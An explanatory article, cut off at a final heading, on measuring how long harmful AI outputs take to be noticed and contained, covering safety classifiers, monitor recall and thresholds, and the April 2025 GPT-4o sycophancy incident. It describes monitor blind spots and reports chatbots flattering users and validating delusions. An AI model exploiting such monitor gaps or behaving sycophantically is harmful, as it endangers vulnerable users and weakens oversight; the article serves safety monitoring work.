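# Detection latency for harmful AI outputs: the time from first occurrence to user report, automated detection and response

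## How harmful outputs are produced, noticed and stopped

Detection latency is the time between an AI system first producing a harmful output and its developer recognising that output as a real problem that needs action. The term applies to chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, to image generators, and to agents, which are AI systems that operate other software as well as writing text. Developers test all of these before release, but the tests miss some problems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives two reasons: laboratory tests leave out much of what real users do, and a model can respond differently to exactly the same input. Some harmful outputs therefore first appear during real use, and the damage depends partly on how long they go unnoticed.

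A harmful output is a reply or action of an AI system that injures someone, helps someone do so, or breaks the developer's safety rules. Injury here includes the five dimensions of harm in the framework from Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), which are physical, psychological, economic, societal, and harm to individual autonomy. When OpenAI described its preparations for releasing the model Astra in September 2026, it included monitoring that can stop "potentially unauthorized activity". For an agent, this might mean logging in to a computer it has no permission to use.

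In practice, most outputs are classed as harmful because they break a developer's safety rules. A reviewer can check a reply against a written rule in minutes, whereas the developer may learn of an injury months later or never. But the same reply can be a violation at one company and acceptable at another, so two developers' latency figures may not measure the same thing.

### From a reply to a fix

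Suppose a user persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a toxin. The developer will probably have a classifier running on the conversation, a program (often itself a language model) that sorts content into categories, here harmful and harmless. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which people label thousands of examples under a written policy and the classifier learns whatever distinguishes the harmful examples from the harmless ones, without ever seeing the policy. The newer models that OpenAI released with that announcement read the policy and the content together and reason about whether the policy forbids the content. A developer can then respond to a new kind of harm by rewriting the policy, without waiting for new training examples, though OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

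A classifier typically scores each reply, say from 0 to 1, for how likely it is to be harmful, and the developer sets the threshold at which the system raises an alert. If the threshold is 0.7 and the toxin reply scores 0.83, the system raises an alert. If the reply scores 0.65, it passes, and the developer then depends on a slower check or a complaint. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists user reports and outside notices alongside automated detection for this reason. A complaint is unlikely in the toxin case, since the user got what he wanted.

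An alert can lead to action on the reply, the account, or both. Anthropic's systems can add instructions that steer Claude's answer during the conversation, and in a narrow set of cases they stop the answer entirely. Decisions about an account tend to involve people. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained reviewers who read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation, and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They may dismiss the alert, pass it on for closer investigation, or find a violation and ban the user, who can appeal. If the conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

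Banning the toxin-maker doesn't stop other people from using the same technique, so the developer also has to repair the safeguard. Anthropic aims to reinforce its classifiers against newly discovered jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards) "within days to weeks", according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). One method is to train a classifier on many variants of the observed attack written by a language model. If a model update caused the problem, the developer can instead roll back to the earlier version.

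These steps take very different amounts of time. An automated check can finish before the user sees anything. OpenAI tells users in the United Kingdom that it aims to review their complaints within 10 business days, or longer for complex reports. Alerts can also wait for human review. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older description of its enforcement work, describes staff prioritising and queueing the cases that need it.

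### Recall and false alarms

A monitor can miss a harmful reply or flag a harmless one. Recall (called power in some papers) is the share of harmful replies that it flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless replies that it flags. Both rates can also be calculated for whole conversations. The table shows the results when a monitor with 96% recall and a false alarm rate of 0.4% checks a million replies, 500 of them harmful. The counts are hypothetical, but both rates are close to ones that developers have published.

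| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 480 | 20 | 500 |
| Harmless replies | 3,998 | 995,502 | 999,500 |
| All replies | 4,478 | 995,522 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor's recall is 96% (480 out of 500), and its false alarm rate is 0.4% (3,998 out of 999,500). Even with these good rates, only about one in nine of the 4,478 alerts sent to reviewers is real, because harmless replies vastly outnumber harmful ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, which matches the proportion of harmful replies in the table, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures count sensitive messages, and harmful replies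 to them are presumably rarer. If 0.01% of replies were harmful, about one in 43 of the same monitor's alerts would be real.

Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 20 missed replies but also flag more harmless ones. The harmful replies it caught would trigger an alert without waiting for a complaint, but the extra false alarms would make every alert wait longer for a reviewer.

The developer needs a better classifier to escape that dilemma. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that OpenAI's early tests of a new classifier for child sexual abuse images suggested reviewers would have 48% fewer images to check while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. The classifier also gives each image a risk score, so reviewers can start with the images most likely to be abusive. El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta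 gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* reports that human reviewers confirmed 72% of its alerts in a test on images from real use, a much higher share than the one in nine above. These results all come from OpenAI's own tests.

Published detection rates need careful reading. The 96% in the table resembles a result in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). OpenAI ran 3,112 prompts designed to provoke forbidden images, and an automated grader, using the consensus of ten judgements, found that 685 of the resulting images broke the rules. A monitor that inspects finished images caught 598 of these (87.3%), and a filter on the prompts caught another 60, for a total of 658 (96.1%). Neither caught the remaining 27. OpenAI gives no false alarm rate for this test, so outsiders can't tell how many harmless images would have been blocked to reach that figure. The rate also depends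 on the grader's accuracy, because the count omits any forbidden image that both the grader and the monitor wrongly accept.

The same test shows that recall alone does not measure how often forbidden images reach users. In the product's "thinking" mode, where the model reasons before it draws, combined recall was only 87.5%. But the model produced forbidden images in 6.7% of attempts, against 22.0% in the ordinary mode, and the share of attempts that ended in an undetected forbidden image was slightly under 1% in both. For the main model in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), 77.0% of adversarial prompts led to a safe image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% would have shown the user a forbidden image. The previous version's figure was 1.64%, a difference too small to be statistically significant in this test. None of these percentages describes ordinary traffic, where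 few people try to provoke a violation.

False alarm rates, by contrast, have to be measured on ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper behind Anthropic's live filters, reports that the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 random conversations from Claude's website, or about 19 conversations. Because nearly all randomly chosen conversations are harmless, this increase is a reasonable stand-in for the false alarm rate per conversation. The rate per reply could be quite different.

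### Blocking a reply and reading the logs

Some monitors check an output before the user sees it. OpenAI's image system inspects each finished picture and withholds it if the monitor finds a violation. The model has then produced a harmful output, but the user never sees it. Other monitors scan stored conversations minutes or days after the user has received the reply.

A blocking monitor has to be fast because every user waits for it, including the great majority who have asked for nothing wrong. It also has to use little computing power. Anthropic's classifiers must process trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and in *Constitutional Classifiers* the filters increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. A monitor that reads logs doesn't keep users waiting, so its developer can give it a larger model, more time per case and the rest of the conversation. Anthropic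 reports that its offline monitors perform better than its live ones because they are not bound by those limits on time and computing, but they cannot intervene right away. Developers can also use the logs to find out how often harmful replies get past the live filters and how often the filters block harmless ones.

How quickly a check must work depends on how fast the harm unfolds. Anthropic's biosecurity advisers judged that most of the ways an AI model could contribute to a biological or chemical weapon involve help over a long period and many interactions. An alert that arrives the next day can still interrupt a project that takes months, but it would come too late for a person in immediate crisis or to stop an agent that needs ten minutes to break into a system.

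Many developers therefore combine the two. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers with high recall to pick out conversations that touch on the subject, and a slower reasoning model then judges only those. The first step needs high recall because any conversation the classifiers miss never reaches the reasoning model. In some circumstances the reasoning model runs while the reply is being sent to the user, and can still intervene if it finds something unsafe. Even with this sorting, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing in some recent OpenAI launches. The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) has a similar design. Its first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier applied to the model's internal activity, and its second is a group of classifiers that needs more computing.

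### Single replies, long conversations and faulty updates

The toxin example is the simplest case, a single bad reply. Detection latency runs from the moment the model produces that reply, which the log records to the second. A reviewer who reads the exchange has most of the evidence.

Harm that builds over many turns (a turn is one user message with the model's reply) has no such obvious beginning. OpenAI acknowledges that a message may look harmless on its own and worrying as part of a pattern, and in May 2026 it described work on recognising harmful intent that emerges gradually, within one conversation or across several. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026), the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging among other things that ChatGPT's agreeable manner reinforced users'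 delusions. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Detection latency in such a case is measured from the first harmful output in the series, but which reply that was may become clear only when someone reads the whole conversation backwards from the end, and two careful investigators could date it weeks apart.

Some misuse is visible only across a whole account. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, which lets it spot automated influence operations whose messages would each seem harmless alone.

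Harmful outputs can also come from a faulty update. The developer releases a new version of the model, or changes the software around it, and the system starts giving bad answers to many users at once. Detection latency is measured from the changed system's first faulty output, which usually comes long before anyone suspects the update. Each user sees only a small part of the problem, and because a model's answers vary anyway, one strange answer is weak evidence of a fault. The fault shows up as a rise in the rate of bad answers across the service, so a reviewer who opens a single conversation may find nothing decisive. There is no user to ban, so the developer has to roll back the update or fix the system.

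Some of the best-documented timelines of this sort concern updates that made answers worse without injuring anyone. They are still relevant to harmful outputs because complaints about bad answers and dangerous ones go through the same reporting and investigation channels, where staff have to decide whether scattered reports reflect a real fault. Rao and colleagues also include both problems in one scheme for post-deployment monitoring, with one category for whether the system still works as intended and another for attacks and misuse.

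People who get garbled answers have good reason to report them, but a person who wanted a harmful answer will not report it. The timeline of a quality problem is therefore a better guide to how long a developer takes to investigate a report than to how long a harmful output can go unreported.

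## The intervals from first occurrence to containment

A complete incident timeline has six timestamps.

| Symbol | Timestamp | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| F | First occurrence | The system produces the harmful output, or the first of a series |
| U | First user report | A user complains about the output |
| A | First automated alert | A classifier or other monitor flags the output |
| R | Recognition | The developer's staff accept that the output is real and needs action |
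| M | First mitigation | A change reduces the harm without ending it |
| C | Containment | The harmful output can no longer reach users or third parties |

The first signal, S, is whichever of U and A comes earlier. The intervals follow by subtraction:

- signal delay = S − F
- recognition delay = R − S
- detection latency = R − F = signal delay + recognition delay
- time to first mitigation = M − R
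- response time = C − R
- time from first occurrence to containment = C − F = detection latency + response time

User reports and automated alerts can come in either order, and recording only one of them can mislead a developer about the cause of a delay. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine at 09:00 on Monday. A classifier raises an alert at 09:01, but the alert sits in a queue. The user complains at 14:00 on Wednesday, and at 16:00 a reviewer reads the complaint and accepts it. Detection latency is 55 hours, and nearly all of it is recognition delay because the first signal came after one minute. A developer that recorded only the complaint would also get 55 hours, but would split it into a signal delay of 53 hours and a recognition delay of two. It would then probably try to improve the classifier, which had worked, instead of fixing the queue.

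The complaint comes before any automated alert when the classifier has no category for the harm or processes the logs only overnight. Sometimes a staff member finds the output by chance, without either signal. Detection latency is then still R − F, but it no longer divides into two parts. An automatic filter can also stop the output before any staff know about it, in which case C precedes R and the response time is negative.

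### Choosing the starting point

Staff can usually look up R, M and C in their own records, but they have to work out F afterwards, and the answer isn't always obvious.

Suppose a developer releases an update on 1 March that makes its chatbot give a dangerous answer about combining two particular medicines. Nobody asks about that pair until 11 March. A user complains on 12 March, and staff accept the complaint on 13 March. Detection took 12 days from the release, or two days from the first dangerous answer. By definition, first occurrence is 11 March. This is fair to the people who run the monitoring, because no classifier could have flagged an answer that didn't exist yet. But better testing could have found the fault before 11 March, so a careful timeline also gives the release date.

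Developers often release an update in stages. If 1% of users get it on Monday, 10% on Tuesday and everyone from Wednesday, and staff recognise a fault early on Friday, detection latency is four days counted from Monday or two counted from Wednesday. Counting from Monday includes the harmful answers that the first 1% received. The developer might prefer to count from Wednesday, as the date of the real release, but that would hide the failure of the staged release to do its main job, which is to catch a fault while few people have it.

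Dating the first occurrence is harder still when no single message is harmful. A man might write to a chatbot every day from 1 June about his suspicion that the neighbours are spying on him, and get mild agreement each time. By 15 June the conversation as a whole is feeding a delusion, and staff recognise this on 22 June. Detection took 21 days from the first message, or seven from the day the pattern became harmful. The 21-day figure seems too harsh, because there was nothing to detect on 1 June, but the seven-day figure depends on a rule for when a pattern becomes harmful, which the developer needs to write before the incident.

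Public health officials already use rules of this sort. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Milestone Dates Reference Guide* (2024), written for officials who time their response to outbreaks, dates the start of an outbreak differently depending on whether the disease is always present or normally absent. A malaria outbreak starts when new cases pass a predetermined threshold, for example 50 per 100,000 people in a district, while an Ebola outbreak starts when the first known patient develops symptoms. A developer could likewise use a threshold for problems such as excessive flattery, which every chatbot produces now and then, and count from the first bad reply for problems such as instructions for making a toxin.

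The Alliance also warns that officials often don't know an outbreak's starting date when they first detect it, and that the date may change as they find earlier cases. In an AI incident, a search of the logs may likewise turn up an earlier harmful reply, so a developer's first estimate of detection latency will tend to be too short.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is a useful case for calculating these intervals because OpenAI published most of the dates. (Anthropic has published comparable timelines for faults in Claude.) The update made the model sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) reproduced an example,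 posted by a critic of AI companies, in which the model offered congratulations in response to a prompt describing someone who had stopped taking medication and left their family, believing that the family was sending radio signals through the walls. Many other replies were merely irritating, but OpenAI's rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and the company accepted that this behaviour raised safety concerns, including for mental health.

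OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday 25 April. Its staff then monitored usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was not behaving as they had expected. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. According to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on Tuesday 29 April that the rollback was complete for free users and would finish for paying users "hopefully later today". Containment therefore falls on 29 April, when the last users got the old version back.

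The new system prompt only mitigated the problem. OpenAI credits it with removing much of the harm, although Aidan McLaughlin, one of the company's model designers, wrote on the Monday that the model should be "slightly better", according to VentureBeat. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, suggested what may be the reason in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Once training has made a model sycophantic, he suggested, the behaviour is part of its weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), and new instructions can't simply switch it off.

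Users were complaining about flattery before the rollout began. Creative Collaboration's *Annoyed ChatGPT users complain about bot’s relentlessly positive tone* (2025), a repost of an Ars Technica article, is dated 21 April. eWeek's *ChatGPT’s Flattery Problem*, citing Ars Technica, describes Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes and links the tone to an earlier update on 27 March. Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates". If the complaints of 21 April were the first user report and 24 April the first occurrence, signal delay would be minus three days, so most of those complaints must have been about an earlier version.

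The earliest dated complaint that could be about the April update comes from Friday 25 April. Someone on X wrote that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately", and Altman agreed and said he would fix it, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025). However, "lately" could refer to the March version. Nolan (2025) reported many more complaints over the weekend in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*. OpenAI's account mentions no automated alert, so a user report seems to have been the first signal.

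In his reply on 25 April, Altman accepted that the problem was real and needed fixing, which fits the definition of recognition, but OpenAI's own account dates recognition to 27 April. The table gives the intervals in days for both dates.

| Interval | Recognition on 25 April | Recognition on 27 April |
|---|---|---|
| Signal delay (from 24 April to 25 April) | 1 | 1 |
| Recognition delay | 0 | 2 |
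| Detection latency | 1 | 3 |
| Time to first mitigation | 2 | Less than 1 |
| Response time | 4 | 2 |
| First occurrence to containment | 5 | 5 |

OpenAI gives dates but few hours, so any of these whole numbers could be wrong by almost a day in either direction.

The later date is better supported. OpenAI's staff knew long before April that their models tended towards flattery. In February 2025, according to Creative Collaboration, they told The Verge, a technology site, that eliminating sycophancy was a priority. If general awareness were enough, recognition would have come before the update existed. Staff had to recognise that this update had made the model bad enough to need immediate action, and the first evidence that they had done so is the prompt change on Sunday night. On that reading, detection latency was three days and response time was two days, about half of which went on the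 rollback itself.

Measured from the update of 27 March, the detection latency is 31 days, about ten times as long. Starting from that update also makes the containment date doubtful, because OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o. If that was the March version, the rollback brought back whatever flattery people were complaining about on 21 April.

### The testers' warning before launch

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off. The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test against the old model, the small number of users who received the new one seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update based on these positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

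The testers noticed something wrong with the model's tone and style, and OpenAI concedes that they were "hinting at something important", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Their concern doesn't count as a signal, which has to be a user report or an automated alert. It doesn't count as recognition either, because the people who could have stopped the launch heard the concern and decided that it didn't require action.

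The warning is also easy to overrate in hindsight. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers feel that something is slightly off about an update that turns out to be fine. If this happens with every second update, managers could learn very little from the warning, but if it is rare, they should have given the warning far more weight. Either way, the timeline should show it as a warning before release, separate from detection latency, because a developer that fails to act on a warning needs a different remedy from one that never receives any.

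The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to OpenAI's training signals, and the company's A/B tests also use that kind of rating. A model that has learned to produce answers people rate highly will do well when people rate its answers. Kelsey Piper, a Vox writer whom Nolan quotes, guessed that users prefer flattering answers when they compare two side by side, but come to hate the flattery once it is everywhere.

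The people in the test were real users, so if the model flattered them as it later flattered everyone else, the first occurrence was during the test, before 24 April. OpenAI hasn't said when the test took place, so three days is best read as a minimum.

### Exposure

Detection latency doesn't show how much harm an incident did. For that the developer needs exposure, the number of harmful outputs delivered, or people reached, before containment. If the system produces harmful outputs at a steady daily rate, h, then

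exposure = h × (C − F), with the time in days.

Exposure, the number of harmful replies produced before containment, is most useful for comparing incidents of the same kind. Suppose one fault produces 40,000 harmful replies a day and the developer contains it in two days, while another produces 50 a day and lasts 90 days. The exposures are 80,000 and 4,500, so the first fault does about 18 times as much damage if every reply is equally harmful. Often they aren't equally harmful. If the first fault's replies were rude and the second's were workable instructions for a nerve agent, the second incident would be much worse.

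When the rate changes, the developer has to count each day's harmful replies separately and add them up. Suppose the system in the staged rollout sends ten million replies a day and one in 1,000 of the updated model's replies is harmful. The update produces 100 harmful replies on Monday, when 1% of users have it, then 1,000 on Tuesday, and 10,000 on each of Wednesday and Thursday. If the developer recognises the fault on Friday morning and contains it immediately, exposure is 21,100. Starting the clock on Wednesday would halve the reported latency but leave out only about 5% of the harmful replies. Recognising and containing the fault on Tuesday morning would have limited exposure to 100.

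Mitigation reduces exposure even when it doesn't end the incident. Outsiders don't know how many harmful replies the April 2025 update produced each day, but the relative effect of the prompt change is easy to work out under an assumption. With a constant rate h, five days would have produced 5h. If the new prompt halved the rate for the last two days, exposure was 3h + 2 × (h ÷ 2) = 4h. Had OpenAI instead begun its 24-hour rollback on Friday 25 April, when Altman first agreed with a complaint, exposure would have been about 2h. (These figures are slightly high, because the update hadn't reached everyone on the first day.)

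Neowin put the service's active users at 500 million. If even one in 10,000 of them received a harmful reply during those five days, that would be 50,000 people.

### How other fields time detection

People in software operations, computer security and public health have measured similar delays for years. They use different start and end points, so their figures aren't directly comparable with detection latency or with one another.

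| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to detect | The service begins to fail | The team learns of the failure |
| Attacker dwell time | The attacker enters the network | Someone detects the attacker, or the attacker makes contact |
| 7-1-7 target | The outbreak emerges | The authorities complete their early response, after separate deadlines for detection and notification |

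Mean time to detect is the average time, over a set of incidents, from the start of a failure to when the operations team learns of it. It is close to detection latency because it is measured from when the service goes wrong, not from when the developer released the faulty code. Some teams measure to the first alert, which in AI terms is signal delay. Others measure to when an engineer responds to the alert, which is closer to detection latency.

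A single slow case can also skew an average. If a team detects four failures in 5, 5, 10 and 10 minutes and a fifth after 30 days, the mean is about six days and the median is ten minutes. Neither number adequately describes a team that notices ordinary failures quickly but has one serious blind spot.

Security companies usually report these intervals as medians. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, defines dwell time as the number of days an attacker is present in a compromised system before anyone detects them. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports a median dwell time of 14 days for incidents Mandiant investigated during 2025, up from 11 the year before. About 12% of the intrusions went undiscovered for more than six months, which the median does not show. The figures exclude intrusions that nobody ever discovered.

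Dwell time starts earlier than detection latency would, because it includes the weeks an attacker may spend inside a network before stealing anything. For the faulty medicine advice, the equivalent clock would start at the release on 1 March rather than at the first dangerous answer on 11 March. Starting early makes sense in security, where the intruder's presence is already a violation, but it makes dwell times look long compared with figures that start from the first harmful act.

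Mandiant also separates cases by who raised the alarm. The median was nine days when the victim found the intrusion itself, 25 when an outsider such as the police reported it, and seven when the attacker made contact, typically with a ransom demand. AI developers can also learn of a failure quickly because the person who caused it reveals it, as when a user who has got round a chatbot's safeguards posts a screenshot to show off. The developer then records a short latency even though its monitoring did not detect the problem.

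Some victims of computer intrusions can no longer establish when the intrusion began, because the logs from that time are gone before anyone looks. According to the executive edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers hidden access, lasted 393 days on average, while companies commonly keep their logs for 90 days. An AI developer that deletes conversations after 30 days would have the same difficulty with any harmful output older than that.

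The 7-1-7 target gives health authorities seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the officials responsible for acting, and seven more to complete their early response. Resolve to Save Lives, a public health organisation, developed it, and institutions including the World Health Organization and the World Bank have adopted it, according to Global Health Now (2026). The targets are demanding but achievable. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that Resolve to Save Lives drew on a study of 296 outbreaks from 2017 to 2019, in which the median was eight days to detection and three to notification. In a separate review of 41 events, 54% met the detection target, 71% the notification target and 49% the response target.

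"Detection" here means the date when anyone first records the event in any system, even as a suspicion in a clinic's logbook, so it is closer to the first signal than to recognition. Notification is closer to recognition, although an official can be told of an outbreak without yet believing in it. The last deadline is for completing early response actions. The 7-1-7 Alliance lists seven, such as starting an investigation, confirming the disease in a laboratory and setting up coordination, and uses the date on which the last relevant one is complete. The disease may still be spreading at that point, so the date doesn't mark containment.

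Separate deadlines for detection, notification and response show where delays occurred, which a single total would not. Lamorde (2023) applied the target to Uganda's 2022 outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola. The outbreak emerged on 5 August. Health workers detected it on 17 September and notified the authorities the same day, and the early response was complete nine days later, on 26 September. Notification was on time and the response was two days late, but detection took 43 of the 52 days. (Lamorde's slide gives 46 days for detection, which doesn't match its own dates.) Detection was slow partly because community surveillance, worn out after Covid, had missed an unusual cluster of deaths.

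The April 2025 update can be scored in the same way. If the problem emerged with the rollout on 24 April, detection took one day and notification took no time, since the complaint went directly to the chief executive. OpenAI finished its response four days later, well within the target. If the problem emerged with the update of 27 March, the first complaint that OpenAI is known to have noted came 29 days later, and the company missed the seven-day detection target by more than three weeks.

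## User reports as a means of detection

People often notice faults in AI systems before automated monitors do. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. Customers or engineers reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. In 14.5% of the serious AI incidents, the service ran normally but gave bad output or had a malfunctioning content filter. Users often discovered these incidents. Conventional monitors detect failed requests, delays and overloaded machines, but a bad answer may cause none of these.

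A developer can evaluate user reports as it would a classifier, by their recall, false alarms and delay. Recall is probably low and depends heavily on the kind of harm.

### Why harm goes unreported

Users have no reason to report a chatbot reply they don't question. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together doesn't know the answer, so a confident wrong reply looks the same as a right one. Even a warning may not make people suspicious. *Safety Nudges* (2026) compared how people responded to flagged chatbot replies in two successive weeks, with visible warnings in the second. After a warning, they asked for sources, checked claims or challenged the chatbot somewhat more often, but the increase was not statistically significant. The study did not measure how often people reported replies.

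Other users like the harmful reply. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used classifiers to find conversations with Claude that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user had visibly come to believe something false. In one group of about 50 conversations with such false beliefs, users had adopted conspiracy theories, such as that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them, and most showed continued belief rather than regret. Ratings were well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, often because they already regretted it.

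A developer that relied on these ratings would therefore notice some harmful advice but count many of the delusional conversations as successes. Users' ratings also helped produce the flattering GPT-4o update. The comparison covers only people who chose to rate a conversation, and each rating applies to the whole conversation, so it can't show which reply the user liked.

People who misuse an AI system won't report it, and their victims may not know that one was involved. For example, someone who loses money to a fraudulent email may not be able to tell that it was written with a chatbot.

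A person in crisis may be unable to report a harmful output. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports, 90 of them from someone other than the user. People who answer such a survey aren't a random sample, but friends and relatives seem to be an important source of reports. A report button inside the chatbot is of little use to them because the conversation is in someone else's account.

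A few of the people interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a study of AI companions, said they had tried to report harm without success. One received a "wall of legalese" from a moderator at the companion service Replika, who suggested that the user had probably tried to jailbreak the system. Another couldn't post a report because of technical failures.

### Measured reporting rates

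Most available figures for chatbots show how often people use the feedback buttons, not what share of harmful replies they report. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 software developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), and about 2% of conversations included a rating.

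*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that members of the public using a chatbot in 2022 gave at least one rating in 19% of conversations. They gave a thumbs-down to 2.2% of replies but marked only 0.1% of replies as inappropriate. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), which describes a chatbot released by Meta, reports that users marked 0.04% of the smaller model's turns and 0.16% of the larger model's as rude or inappropriate.

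None of these figures measures recall, the share of inappropriate replies that users report. If users mark 0.1% of replies as inappropriate, they may be catching nearly every inappropriate reply or only one in fifty, depending on how many the chatbot produces.

Surveys about social media give a closer estimate of how often users report harm, because they ask people who encountered it whether they reported it. In a Singapore survey described by Mothership (2024), 27% of those who came across harmful content reported it to the platform. Internet Matters, a British child-safety organisation, found that 71% of children had experienced harm online but only 36% said they had reported it. An older survey in Research Live's *One in six young people flag harmful content online* put reporting at 17%. These surveys probably overstate the share of harmful posts that anyone reports, because a person who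 sees ten and reports one can truthfully answer yes. Thousands of people may see the same post and any of them can report it, whereas a harmful chatbot reply usually has only one reader.

According to platform records cited by Research Live, user reports led to nearly 5% of the 85.8 million items that TikTok removed in the last quarter of 2021, and to about 6.6% of Instagram's 43.8 million removals. These shares are low partly because the platforms' own systems removed so much before users could report it.

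Many people don't expect a report to achieve anything. Eight in ten of those who reported content in the Singapore survey had problems with the process, such as receiving no update or seeing the content stay up. Internet Matters found that four in ten British children agreed that platforms don't respond or take too long. Chatbot users have similar reasons for not giving feedback. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 people. Of the 78 who explained why they hadn't given feedback, 27 didn't know they could. Of the 152 who had sent written comments, only 17 appear to have received any follow-up.

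### Three faults in Claude in 2025

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of problems that users noticed and its own tests missed. In both cases Claude gave worse answers, but neither account describes an injury or a breach of safety rules. Users had good reason to complain, yet Anthropic needed weeks to find most of the causes.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults. The first began on 5 August 2025, when some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing (how a service spreads requests across its servers) unintentionally raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent,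 during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server as the first.

Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September. It completed the rollout on its own platform and Google Cloud on 16 September, and on Amazon's service on 18 September. Google Cloud and Amazon's service had far fewer misrouted requests than Anthropic's own platform.

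The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on some servers. Claude occasionally produced text that made no sense in context, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer, or obvious errors in code. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third problem came from new code for choosing the next token. The code exposed an existing bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions, and the bug sometimes excluded the most probable token. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug until Anthropic removed it, believing that it had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug's behaviour could change when engineers switched on debugging tools. Anthropic rolled the code back for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and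 for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with the bug. It also rolled the code back for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though it couldn't reproduce the bug there. The postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August as the date of the new code, and Anthropic's public status page, *Model output quality* (2025), gives 26 August.

Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, as the complaints became more frequent and persistent. If the early complaints were about the routing fault, the signal delay was at most a few days, and recognition delay accounted for most of the three to four weeks before Anthropic identified the problem. But at least some of those complaints may not have reflected a new problem.

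Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that writes a faulty line may notice and correct it before the test ends, so the test still counts as a pass, but a user sees a slower and more erratic assistant. The company also said that it had relied too heavily on evaluations whose results varied too much to reveal a small decline. Trying changes on small groups of users first didn't expose the faults either.

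Privacy rules slowed the investigation. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. A user report can give engineers access to the conversation as well as alert them to the problem.

### Why a small fault is hard to see in complaints

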